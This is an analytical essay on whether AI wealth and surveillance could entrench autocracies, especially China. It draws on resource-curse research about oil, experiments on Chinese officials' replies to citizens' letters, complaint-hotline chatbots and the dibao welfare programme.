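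Officials can also misuse a system that works. In 2022, when depositors tried to travel to protest over a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as part of the calibration problem, but the system had not malfunctioned. The public outrage that followed damaged trust in a system that the central government relied on.

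Weber gives the strongest reply. He argues that cameras and sensors now let the centre bypass local officials, whose hopes of promotion give them a reason to distort reports. Cross-provincial data systems already cover the regions around Beijing and Shanghai, which have about 283 million inhabitants, or a fifth of China's population, and the party plans a national command centre. Reports from Tibet still pass through layers of bureaucrats, but Weber expects that to change too. If he is right, officials will be less able to distort information about anything a camera can see, such as a riot or a traffic jam. Local debt, corruption and the reasons for a riot are harder to observe this way. Somebody, or some AI system, also has to choose which of the 700 million camera feeds to bring to a leader's attention, so the threshold problem recurs in the capital.

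### A ruler who gets his own views back

Data can mislead a ruler who has already decided what it means, even if no one has falsified it. Farrell and colleagues were responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argued in 2018 that AI could make the concentration of information, once the main handicap of dictatorships, their decisive advantage. They think the leader's ideology will shape what the state trains its AI to look for and how officials read the output, so the results will reflect the leader's prejudices but seem objective. The state then acts on the results, and its actions produce new data that seem to confirm them. If police mostly arrest members of one minority, a system trained on arrest records will flag more of that minority, and the next year's records will look even more convincing. The same thing happens in democracies, but there a newspaper, a court or the minority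 itself can object.

Evidence for the feedback loop comes from the United States. Pluralistic describes how Kristian Lum and William Isaac used PredPol, a predictive policing product, to predict where drug use would occur in Oakland, California, in 2011, based on the city's 2010 drug arrests. PredPol pointed to a mainly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although a national health survey indicated drug use across the city. When they simulated the arrests police would make by following the predictions and added them to the data, PredPol recommended the neighbourhood more strongly.

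Researchers have also shown that censorship and propaganda influence AI models. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings, which represent each word by the words that appear near it, on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the government regularly blocks. The two sets linked words such as "democracy" and "freedom" to very different adjectives. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, adding news scripted by the Chinese state to a model's training data shifted its political answers in the government's favour more than adding other Chinese media did, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. A minister who asks such a model about public discontent could therefore get answers that repeat the state's own propaganda.

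But rulers were misled by flatterers before they had AI. Farrell and colleagues themselves cite Vladimir Putin's misjudgement of Ukrainian morale in 2022, which did not involve machine learning. AI advisers should be compared with frightened human ones, who, unlike AI, have careers to protect. A ruler can also keep an uncensored model for himself, much as autocracies already run private opinion polls that only officials may read. Political censorship also doesn't seem to have ruined Chinese models for other work. In Truex's interview, Pan said that they perform very well on most tasks, though DeepSeek once deleted her whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall because it had touched on Mao. Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and welcomed Yang's experiment as proper evidence. However, that experiment is evidence about censorship and gives little indication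 of whether AI advice makes a dictator's decisions worse.

Sometimes the state has the information and still decides badly. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to eat dumplings. Weber notes that the authorities could watch the rides on cameras and drones for weeks but let them grow, then abruptly shut them down in November when bicycles clogged the highway. A forecast of dissent would not have helped much, since the students waved national flags and were not protesting. An AI system might have predicted the size of the crowd, but officials still had to make the political decision of whether to allow it, and they made it late.

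### Prosperity and rising expectations

A rich state that monitors its citizens closely has fewer excuses for failing them. China's security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these complaints draw anger away from the central leadership. Weber argues that a national AI system would weaken this defence. If Beijing can see every street, citizens may reasonably ask why it has not fixed their problems. AI wealth would make that question harder to answer, because the government could not blame a lack of money. People also tend to expect more as they have more. Like the younger Mexican voters who turned away from the PRI, a generation raised on AI abundance might take it for granted and want things that money does not buy, such as fair courts or a say in who governs.

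The argument has force because an autocracy cannot grant the last of these without ceasing to be one. Its weakness is that unmet expectations rarely lead to revolution. The centre can go on punishing local officials in public, and it does not have to reveal how much it sees. It can also deliver much of what people ask for. Weber describes chatbots in Hangzhou that answer residents' questions about city services, and the authorities hope to deal with complaints before people become angry. Pan told Truex that people who notice only a fall in street crime are unlikely to oppose surveillance.

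Weber thinks the Chinese regime remains deeply vulnerable, but he also reports research finding that regimes that rely on digital repression last longer than those that do not. This may be partly because richer and better organised regimes are more able to adopt it. He stresses the danger of economic failure, arguing that cameras and robots could not contain the unrest if the party stopped delivering prosperity. A regime with a large and steady income from AI would face that danger less often, provided the income kept its people content.

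## Does windfall income keep autocrats in power?

Oil is the nearest precedent for government income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. Some autocracies have lived on oil revenue for half a century while others had to tax wages and trade, so if such income keeps rulers in power, the historical record should show it. Political scientists have argued about that record for 25 years, partly because they measure different things. Some ask whether oil makes a country less democratic, others whether it stops autocracies from becoming democracies, and only a few whether regimes with oil last longer.

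### Oil and democracy

For a long time, the claim that oil blocks democracy came mainly from specialists on the Middle East, where almost every government was autocratic and there was little to compare. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10 (most democratic), with the value of its fuel exports five years earlier as a share of GDP. He controlled for income per person, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's own earlier score, so the results mostly reflect how regimes changed over five years.

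States with more oil became less democratic. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports, about 14 percentage points of GDP, lowered a state's democracy score by 0.49 points. A state with fuel exports worth about 45% of GDP, like Angola or Kuwait in the mid-1990s, would score 1.5 points lower. The effect was largest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head, a new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. At $8,000 a head, the same field would lower it by 0.16.

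Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. This difference is relevant to AI because the theory of the rentier state predicts it. Farming employs many people and pays private owners, while mines and wells employ few people and governments usually take much of the profit.

Ross was less successful at finding out why oil had this effect. One possible reason is that oil states tax little and spend freely, so citizens have less cause to demand a say. Another is that they can afford larger security forces. Ross tested each idea by adding a measure of it to the calculation and checking how much the effect of oil shrank. It shrank by 17% after allowing for taxes, 7% for government consumption and 6% for military spending. Even added together, which probably overstates their joint effect, these figures leave more than two-thirds of the oil effect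 unexplained. The effect of taxes also disappeared within two or three years. Rulers who need no taxes may be able to ignore their people, but in these data that accounts for only a small part of oil's effect.

The results were also sensitive to geography. When Ross allowed for lasting differences between the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and the rest of the world, the oil effect fell by about 40%. When he allowed for the Arabian Peninsula instead of the whole Middle East, the effect fell by 60% but remained statistically significant. Ross reports in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

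### Why comparisons between and within countries disagree

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that the right test is to compare each country with itself over time. Countries differ in lasting ways that no dataset records, such as how a colonial power drew their borders or whether a ruling family was already in power when drilling began. If such differences make a country both autocratic and reliant on oil, a comparison between countries will make oil look like the cause of the autocracy. Autocracy can also increase reliance on oil, because a dictator who ruins farms and factories raises oil's share of the economy without any new drilling.

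Haber and Menaldo assembled records going back to 1800 and tested whether a country became less democratic as its own resource income grew. They found no such systematic tendency. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources, and judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected and that eight might have suffered.

Two invented countries show how the choice of comparison changes the answer.

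| | Oil income per person, 1975 | Oil income per person, 2005 | Democracy score, 1975 | Democracy score, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with oil | $200 | $4,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Country without oil | $0 | $0 | 3 | 7 |

The oil country's score rose by one point while its oil income grew twentyfold. The score of the country without oil rose by four points over the same period, so oil may have reduced the oil country's gain by three points. The gap between the two countries was five points in 2005, but two of those points were there before the oil money came. Comparing the countries only in 2005 could therefore overstate the harm done by oil, while following only the oil country could miss it.

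In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) criticize Haber and Menaldo for tracking the 53 oil states without comparing them to states without oil. Most of the oil states became more democratic, but states without oil democratized much more. Haber and Menaldo's main calculations include other countries and account for worldwide changes from year to year, so this criticism does not apply to them. Andersen and Ross object that those calculations average together periods in which oil money went to different people.

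No country produced oil between 1800 and 1860, and in 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person a year, in 2007 dollars. By 2006, 49 did. More importantly, until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies known as the Seven Sisters kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, and nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. If oil helps rulers by giving them money to spend, it could not have helped them much before these changes.

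Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's calculations, again comparing each country with itself over time, but let the effect of oil change around 1980. They found no strong sign of a curse before the break. After it, oil strongly reduced moves toward democracy, and the result held for any break year from 1982 to 1990. In a simple count, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

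The timing fits the nationalisations but does not prove that they caused the change. After 1980, a wave of new democracies also emerged in Latin America, Eastern Europe and parts of Africa, but the wave largely missed the Middle East, where many of the biggest oil producers were. Controlling for worldwide changes does not account for a wave that spread region by region. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, consider whether oil does political harm only in particular periods or places. The United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource income and stayed democratic, and oil arguably helped to fund decades of democracy in Venezuela.

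Comparing each country with itself over time can miss a real effect, even though it avoids the false effects that can appear when countries are compared with one another. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, the cases that inspired the theory, have been both rich in oil and autocratic for nearly the whole period with good data. Because neither their regime type nor their reliance on oil changed much, they contribute almost nothing to a comparison over time.

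The evidence that oil hinders democracy is stronger after 1980 than Haber and Menaldo's overall result suggests, but oil seems to have had this effect only once governments, rather than foreign companies, received the money.

### Oil and the survival of regimes

*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2015) examines whether oil keeps a particular regime in power. An autocratic regime can give way either to democracy or to a rival autocratic group. After allowing for lasting differences between the units they compare, Wright, Frantz and Geddes find that higher oil income helps autocracies survive by lowering the risk that a rival group will take over. They rule out a lower chance of democratisation as the explanation. They also find that dictatorships spend more on their armed forces as oil income rises, which may discourage coups.

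This finding partly reconciles the two camps. Oil could protect the rulers who have it even if Haber and Menaldo are right that it does not stop countries from becoming democratic. But the finding conflicts with Andersen and Ross, who do find that oil is linked to less democratisation after 1980. The disagreement may come partly from the periods studied, since pooling the decades before and after the nationalisations dilutes an effect that began with them.

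The protection also covers only part of a regime's risk. Suppose an autocracy faces the average yearly risk of breakdown, about 5%, and half of that comes from rival autocrats. If oil income halved the risk from rivals and changed nothing else, the total risk would fall to 3.75% and the expected lifespan would rise from 20 years to about 27. That would matter a great deal to the ruler, but the regime would still be far from permanent. Its longer survival is also not obviously bad for citizens. In *How oil helps dictatorships survive*, a summary for general readers, Frantz, Geddes and Wright point out that oil may spare people the violence of a collapse that would only bring in another dictatorship, though they note that oil is also associated with the outbreak of civil war.

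The effect of a windfall also seems to depend on how secure the ruler already is. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, find that natural resource windfalls have no effect on democracies and almost none on deeply entrenched autocracies, but make moderately entrenched autocracies significantly more autocratic. In their model, rulers decide how open to make political competition and challengers decide whether to try to unseat them. Extra income makes power more valuable to both, so a ruler who fears a challenge has more reason to shut down competition, while one who has already shut it down can do little more to restrict it.

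By this reasoning, AI income would change politics most in countries where a president has bent the rules but could still lose, and least in China, where no party may compete for power. But a country already near the bottom of a scale of democracy cannot fall much further, so a windfall could have "almost no effect" on an entrenched autocracy's score and still lower its ruler's yearly risk of losing power.

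How rulers spend windfall income may matter as much as how much they receive. Cash handouts are easy to stop, which is the weakness Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Knutsen and Rasmussen (2018) argue in *The Autocratic Welfare State* that old-age pensions avoid this problem. Pensions are promised over decades, so people counting on one have a reason not to support an uprising that might cancel it. Using long-run data from around the world, they find that autocracies with pension programmes are less likely to break down. Autocracies have tended to give pensions to groups whose support they need, such as soldiers and civil servants, rather than to everyone.

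Regimes competent enough to run a pension system may last longer anyway, so the pensions may not explain all of that difference. Their effect also depends on people expecting that a new government would not pay them. Most pension schemes are funded partly by contributions from wages, which are at risk if an uprising wrecks the economy. If the money came from AI systems that survived a change of government, a rival could credibly offer to pay the same pensions. Pensions might therefore buy less loyalty in an economy that runs on AI than in one that runs on wages.

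### How far AI income resembles oil

Ross uses the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people are involved in producing it. AI seems likely to meet the last condition, since a finished data centre needs few staff, but whether it meets the other two is much less certain.

In the United States and China, AI income goes first to companies. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centres in China, run by over 60 operators. Their total capacity is more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. The largest cloud company leases about a fifth of the Chinese capacity. The government can tax or pressure these companies, but it does not receive their income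 directly, as it would from a state-owned oil well.

Gulf governments are investing in AI directly. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Humain in May 2025. The same month, OpenAI announced that G42, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser, would build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Like oil, ventures like these could give rulers income that they don't have to collect through taxes. For now, though, the Gulf states are mostly spending oil income on AI assets. American companies design the chips and will run the Abu Dhabi cluster, so much of the return will go abroad.

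An autocracy that rents its AI from abroad is in a similar position to oil-producing countries before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to hinder democracy only when governments captured that profit, which this autocracy has not done with AI. Capturing it would also be harder than it was with oil. A government that expropriates an oil company keeps the oil field, but one that seizes a data centre can run it for a while and still depends on others for the next generation of chips, the engineers and often the models.

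AI equipment also ages far faster than an oil field. Drago and Laine say that AI income, unlike oil, does not run out. That may be true of the software, but the machines have to be replaced. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus in the United States costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, the owner must spend about $5.5 billion a year to replace it.

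So far the AI industry as a whole is spending more than it earns. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the combined yearly capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, from roughly $97 billion to over $400 billion. It should pass $800 billion in 2026, exceeding the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time, and they are increasingly covering the difference with leases, joint ventures and private credit. The profits may come later, as they did for many oil fields. But a government that wanted AI income today would first have to find a great deal of money, while an oil state can often let a foreign company pay for the drilling and then take a share of the oil.

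AI income can also differ from oil income in who pays for it. An oil exporter sells to foreigners, so its income does not depend on how its own citizens are doing. A country that sells AI services mainly at home depends on what local companies, households and ministries can afford. If AI also put many of those households out of work, the state would draw its revenue from a shrinking group of customers, mostly business owners, who could bargain with the ruler much as taxpayers once did.

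Competition could also keep the rent small. Everlyn and colleagues mention several strong Chinese models, including Kimi K3, that anyone can download. If good models are free, their developers cannot charge much, and the gains go to whoever owns the computers or uses the models well. When the users are ordinary businesses spread across the country, AI raises incomes much as electricity did. A government would then have to tax people and companies to get its share, so AI wealth would be much less like oil wealth.

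A state could still collect AI rents by owning the data centres, banning foreign competitors and exporting AI services, and the richest Gulf monarchies could probably afford to try. The oil studies would then apply more closely. Under today's arrangements, they suggest a smaller effect than the term "intelligence curse" implies.

### How much AI income there is so far

AI has raised national income only slightly even in the United States, which has built the most AI infrastructure. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what output would have been without the extra spending on data centres since mid-2024. That spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but it raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly three-quarters of it went on imports. Including the effect of the rise in the stock market brings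 the total to about 0.6%. If spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the data centres alone would add about 0.7% to GDP by the end of 2028.

These figures measure the effect of building data centres, not of using them. Furman leaves out any gains in productivity, which he calls "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, likewise find small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, and the figures could soon be out of date because AI is changing so quickly. But they show that the United States, which has the most computing power of any country, does not yet have the abundance that would let a government stop relying on taxpayers.

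China has less AI computing capacity than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit for comparing AI hardware, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost of the site at $6.4 billion and projects that it will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

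China could make up some of the difference by building more sites, since a single site is a crude measure of a country. Electricity is unlikely to stop it. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, argue that China's rapidly growing power supply could help it narrow the gap. Chips are the tighter limit, in large part because of American export controls. According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei makes fewer and less powerful chips than Nvidia, leaving it with roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing output. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to narrow from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to widen.

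Decisions made in Washington can therefore change how much AI an autocracy has. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. Sanctions have similarly constrained oil exporters, but they mostly limit what those countries can sell, whereas export controls on chips limit how much AI an autocracy can produce, including AI for its own police.

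## Does answering citizens' requests stand in for elections?

A government that lived on AI income would have little financial reason to listen to its citizens. Chinese officials already receive requests from many people who bring in little or no revenue. Poor households use city and county online mailboxes and message boards to ask for help, including dibao, a minimum-income payment that costs the government money. These people cannot vote the officials out. If officials answer them anyway, they must have some motive other than taxes and votes, and AI might strengthen or remove it.

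### One letter, four versions

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, investigated this motive by writing to officials. They found online forums on the government websites of 2,227 of China's 2,869 counties and posted a letter in 2,103 of them. The letter came from an invented man with a common name, who said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, his son had school fees to pay, and the neighbourhood committee had told him he did not qualify for dibao. He asked the county for help.

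Some counties received only this request, while others received it with a sentence or two added. In one version, the man mentioned that people around him had the same problem and that they would decide together what to do if the county could not help. In another, he warned that he would have to report the matter to higher officials. In the last, he described himself as a long-standing member of the Communist Party who had always followed its leadership. Because the researchers assigned the letters at random, the added words are the most likely explanation for any large difference in the replies.

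| Version of the letter | Counties that replied | Gave detailed information | Replied where anyone could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 32% | 18% | 21% |
| Hint of acting together | 42% | 25% | 32% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 36% | 18% | 25% |

Hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points and threatening to tell superiors raised it by 8, but the gap between the two is too small to distinguish from chance. Most people who commented on the design beforehand had thought the hint was too mild to have any effect. Claiming party loyalty added 4 points, which is not statistically significant. Such claims may still help, since the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 10 points, and they did help in counties with active forums.

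Officials also made a larger share of their replies public when the man hinted at collective action (76%) than when he sent the plain letter (66%) or threatened to go to their superiors (64%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply is an easy way to reach all the neighbours who share a grievance, while an official who fears his superiors would rather settle the matter quietly.

The experiment measures only replies, because the man requesting help was invented and could not collect a benefit. To test payments, the researchers would have had to recruit real poor families in hundreds of places, and they wanted to take up as little of officials' time as possible. A county office also could not have granted the money based on a post alone, because the township has to assess the household first. Since the experiment counted replies, the 32% includes ones that only complained of a missing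 address. Better replies gave the local income line, listed the next steps and supplied a phone number. Chen and colleagues think counties that sent these better replies may also be more willing to act, but they did not test this.

### Why officials answer harmless letters

Even without a threat, about a third of counties replied. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, found something similar in prefectures, which are large cities with their surrounding counties. In 2012 and 2013 they sent 1,225 letters to the "Mayor's Mailbox" and similar channels, and 43% received a helpful answer. The rate was about the same for recent graduates who wanted to start a business (45%) and migrant workers asking about the minimum wage (46%). Neither request seems likely to lead to unrest.

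Politicians in democracies are often no better than Chinese prefectures at answering citizens. In similar tests that Distelhorst and Hou collected, American state legislators answered 57% of questions about registering to vote and 42% of questions about unemployment, Italian local officials answered 33% of theirs, and South African councillors 22%. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and a Chinese prefecture has a large bureaucracy serving nearly four million people on average, while a state legislator has a handful of staff. Elections don't guarantee better replies even when the offices are alike. *Direct Election, Bureaucratic Appointment and Local Government Responsiveness in Taiwan*, a study in *The China Quarterly*, finds that elected local officials in Taiwan reply less often than appointed ones, and that their replies are shorter and worse.

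Reply rates are a poor measure of how accountable a government is to its people, because Taiwanese voters can remove an official who ignores them, while a Chinese letter writer can only hope that somebody higher up will.

Distelhorst and Hou argue that officials answer harmless letters because the ruler needs information. Suppose a worker is owed 1,000 yuan in wages and thinks a letter to the mayor has a one-in-five chance of getting it back. The letter is worth 200 yuan to her on average, so she will write if she values the time it takes at less than that. If the office ignores her and she lowers her estimate to one in twenty, the next letter is worth 50 yuan and she may not bother. The office then stops hearing about employers who don't pay. Replies keep people writing, so officials learn about problems while they are still small. Distelhorst and Hou read 100 letters that ten cities had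 posted online. Most concerned public services such as pensions, roads and heating, 17% asked officials to step into a dispute, and 4% reported corruption, a figure that is probably too low because officials choose what to post.

This theory predicts better service where more people need it. Prefectures with less farming and more strikes answered more letters, but those with richer local governments did not once Distelhorst and Hou controlled for other factors. However, officials may have answered out of fear rather than a wish for information, since strikes could make them nervous about everyone who writes. Distelhorst and Hou accept that their data cannot rule this out.

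### From replies to money

Some petitions seem to change what governments spend. *From Internet to Social Safety Net* (Jiang, Meng and Zhang, 2019) studies the Local Leader Message Board, a national website where anyone can post a petition to the party secretary or government head of their area. A central media organisation runs the site, so a mayor cannot delete an embarrassing complaint. By August 2016 it held more than 900,000 petitions, and local governments had replied to about 60% of them. Jiang and colleagues estimate from a hand-sorted sample of 3,500 that 45% of petitions came from villages, small towns and suburbs, which are mostly poorer than the cities.

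To find out whether the petitions influenced policy, they collected over 4,400 of the annual work reports in which local governments set out their plans. They ran software that groups words which tend to appear together. One group covered welfare, with terms such as "medical insurance" and "social insurance", and made up about 8% of an average report. They then compared each of 299 cities with itself over time. When a city received more petitions than usual (about 155 more, for a typical city), the share of the next year's report devoted to welfare rose by roughly half a percentage point.

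Half a point is about the difference between 8% and 8.5% of a document, and writing a document commits a government to little. The dibao result is more persuasive. Where rural people sent more petitions about money, such as compensation for land or aid for the poor, the rural dibao programme later covered more people and households and spent more. Petitions from city residents had no clear effect, and neither did rural petitions about other matters.

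The petitions were not randomly assigned, so a factory closure could have produced both more petitions and more families who qualified for aid. Jiang and colleagues controlled for employment, city finances and recorded protests, and found little sign that welfare policy drove the petitions rather than the reverse. Their result is therefore credible, though less secure than that of the letter experiment. They conclude that the internet may help the regime last by improving government without political reform, but this is a conjecture because their data cover welfare plans and payments, not the regime's survival.

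Public anger seems to influence officials more than information does. *Social Media and Government Responsiveness* finds that in cities where social media users reacted strongly to unsafe vaccines, governments bought more of their vaccines through transparent procurement and switched from small local suppliers to reputable outside ones. Posts hostile to the government drove the change, while posts containing investigative information did not. The effect was larger where local officials faced more political pressure from above. This is evidence against the view that officials respond mainly to gather information, because the investigative posts contained more of it.

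Cai and Zhou's *Online Political Participation in China* (2019) finds that local governments choose how to respond to a complaint based on the pressure it creates and the cost of fixing the problem. The central government behaved similarly early in the pandemic. Langer, Wang and Duckett's *Social media and policy change* (2025) finds that it sometimes changed policy on a subject that was prominent online, and was more likely to do so when the change was cheap, narrow, easy to coordinate and in line with existing priorities. Petitioners can get a road repaired or an aid programme enlarged this way, but they cannot easily change what the government wants, as an election can.

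### Seeing other people's requests

Answering citizens' requests might win the regime supporters, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in 29 provincial capitals, in which about a tenth of residents had made a complaint or suggestion to local government, and 55% of those said they had received help. They also cite research in rural China suggesting that a positive response makes people more supportive of the regime.

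People other than the requester see only the complaint. During the covid pandemic, a new government initiative let people post requests for medical help publicly on social media. In *Authoritarian responsiveness and political attitudes during COVID-19*, Wei, Yao and Zhang (2023) showed real examples of these posts to participants in a survey experiment. The posts did not improve participants' ratings of the government's effectiveness, and sometimes lowered them. The researchers also analysed over 10,000 Weibo posts, in which criticism of the government far outweighed praise. They think the requests drew attention to failures that readers might not otherwise have noticed.

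A pandemic is an extreme case, since a plea for a hospital bed is much more alarming than a complaint about a pothole. The people in the experiment were also onlookers, and a family that got the bed may have felt quite differently. Even so, the result shows a drawback of the public replies that counties prefer when they fear collective action. These replies calm the neighbours who share the problem but also reveal it to everyone else. Private answers would avoid this, and AI makes them much cheaper.

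### Chatbots on the hotline

Most Chinese cities run a complaints hotline on the number 12345. Beijing's had about 1,700 staff and received 40,000 to 50,000 calls a day in 2023, according to the pseudonymous Soon Kueh, in *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*. Since early 2025, cities have been adding language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models answer simple questions, write up complaints and assign them to departments.

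The governments that use these systems report large gains. Liaoning province's hotline used to take ten minutes to pass a complaint to the right office and now takes seconds, its head of technology told an interviewer. Guangzhou's city government reports 43% shorter waits for callers and 97% accuracy in directing calls, according to China Services Info's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*. These are the governments' own figures, and they measure how quickly and accurately complaints are routed, not whether they are resolved.

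Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University surveyed 36 major cities and found that only 14 offered AI help on their hotline websites, Soon Kueh reports. All 14 systems could answer questions, but only five could file a complaint and three could transfer a call intelligently. The researchers judged the systems weak at solving problems. The tools are changing quickly, however. In March 2026 Shenzhen's Futian district launched an AI agent for its officials that can break down complex tasks and make some decisions by itself, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026).

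In its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China encourages departments to use AI to answer the public, sort incoming calls and judge policies from public feedback, but it sets limits. It wants the models to support officials, not replace them, and it tells departments to check the models' answers, because an invented one would damage the government's credibility. Departments must also decide which questions a model should refuse and watch for "sensitive content". A chatbot will probably answer a resident who asks about an unpaid pension, but it may refuse one who asks why the mayor's brother won the road contract. An office whose chatbot refuses such questions will hear less about corruption.

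The rules could also strengthen oversight. Under them, county governments should, in principle, use the models and computers of the government above them instead of building their own. If complaints pass through a shared system, a city can see which of its counties leave them unanswered, even if nobody threatens to report them. Shenzhen has already merged 537 complaint channels into one and sorts the complaints into more than 4,000 categories. Soon Kueh explains that officials' evaluations depend partly on social stability, which gives them a reason to deal with small complaints early. It also gives them a reason to mark unresolved complaints as resolved.

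### If protest stops being a threat

Officials in these studies respond to pressure. If AI monitoring lets the police prevent protests, county officials will no longer worry when citizens hint at acting together, and they may stop answering requests.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Distelhorst and Hou don't show how many officials would still answer citizens if unrest were impossible. In the letter experiment by Chen and colleagues, the reply rate was 42% with the hint of protest and 32% without it. But the officials who received the plain letter also worked in a country where protests happen, and some may have replied for that reason. Three-quarters of the replies would therefore not necessarily survive if the threat of protest disappeared. Neither study compared places with more and less surveillance.

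Oversight by superiors could keep local officials answering requests, provided the superiors still care. They may care for reasons unrelated to protest, because a county that pockets dibao money is stealing from the state, and letters from the people it cheated are an easy way to find out. But much of what superiors worry about is unrest. Chen and colleagues point out that local officials may fear protest mainly because it damages their careers, in which case pressure from citizens works partly through the officials' superiors. If monitoring convinced leaders that unrest was no longer a danger, they might stop punishing county officials for provoking it.

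Monitoring can also give the state some of the information it gets from letters. A state that can read payroll records does not need a worker to report unpaid wages, so by Distelhorst and Hou's reasoning it has less reason to answer her letter. Letters would still have some value, because records seldom show what people want or whom they blame.

AI also lowers the cost of replying, since a model can write a courteous, accurate answer for almost nothing, but a new road or a dibao payment costs what it did before. If Cai and Zhou are right that officials weigh pressure against expense, weaker pressure and cheap text should produce more replies and fewer repairs. In an experiment that counted replies, this would look like progress. A better measure would be how many refused applicants get their payments after they complain. A decline in letters over time might also be a sign of the problem,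 since people who get polite answers but no help should eventually stop writing.

Citizens can put pressure on a county government by complaining to the city or province above it. The central leadership has no superior, so pressure on it has to come from its own elite or from street protests. China's leadership retreated from zero-covid after the blank-paper protests of 2022, though the cost of the lockdowns was also pushing it to do so. If AI monitoring had prevented those protests, the lockdowns might have lasted longer, even if officials had kept answering letters about broken heating.

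## Does targeted aid buy quiet? The evidence from dibao

The man in the letter experiment was asking for dibao, and counties replied to him more often when he hinted that he and his neighbours might act together. A reply costs the state almost nothing, but payments cost more. A government with AI income could afford far more of them, so it matters whether the money itself keeps people quiet. Dibao is a good case for testing this because China's leaders created it partly to calm protest, and local staff decide household by household who receives it.

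### Relief for laid-off workers

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization, its leaders ordered weak state-owned firms to dismiss tens of millions of workers. Most were unskilled, over 35 and used to a job for life, and many protested. *China's Old Working Class* (Solinger, 2022) cites a World Bank estimate that employment in state and urban collective firms fell from 145 million in 1994 to 72 million in 2006.

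The government responded with dibao. In 1997 it told local governments to set up an urban scheme by the end of 1999, and in 2007 it extended the programme to the countryside. *Buying Inertia* (Pan 2015), a doctoral dissertation on the politics of dibao, quotes then-premier Zhu Rongji saying that the programme supported social stability and the reform of state firms. Urban recipients rose from 2.8 million in 1999 to 23.2 million in 2009.

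Protests over the layoffs became less common in the 2000s, but it is hard to tell how much dibao contributed. The economy was also growing fast, and the laid-off workers were getting older. Every city had to adopt the programme within about two years, so there is no group of cities without it for comparison.

Solinger does not consider dibao social assistance, because its designers never aimed to lift anyone out of poverty. In a 2007 survey of 1,209 people in six cities, only 3% to 7% thought the payments covered their basic needs. A man in Chongqing told an interviewer that he had worked for four months, earned 500 yuan and lost 840 yuan in dibao as a result. Families that bought a computer could also lose their benefit. In Solinger's view, the programme kept former workers and their children too ill or too badly schooled to make trouble or get ahead.

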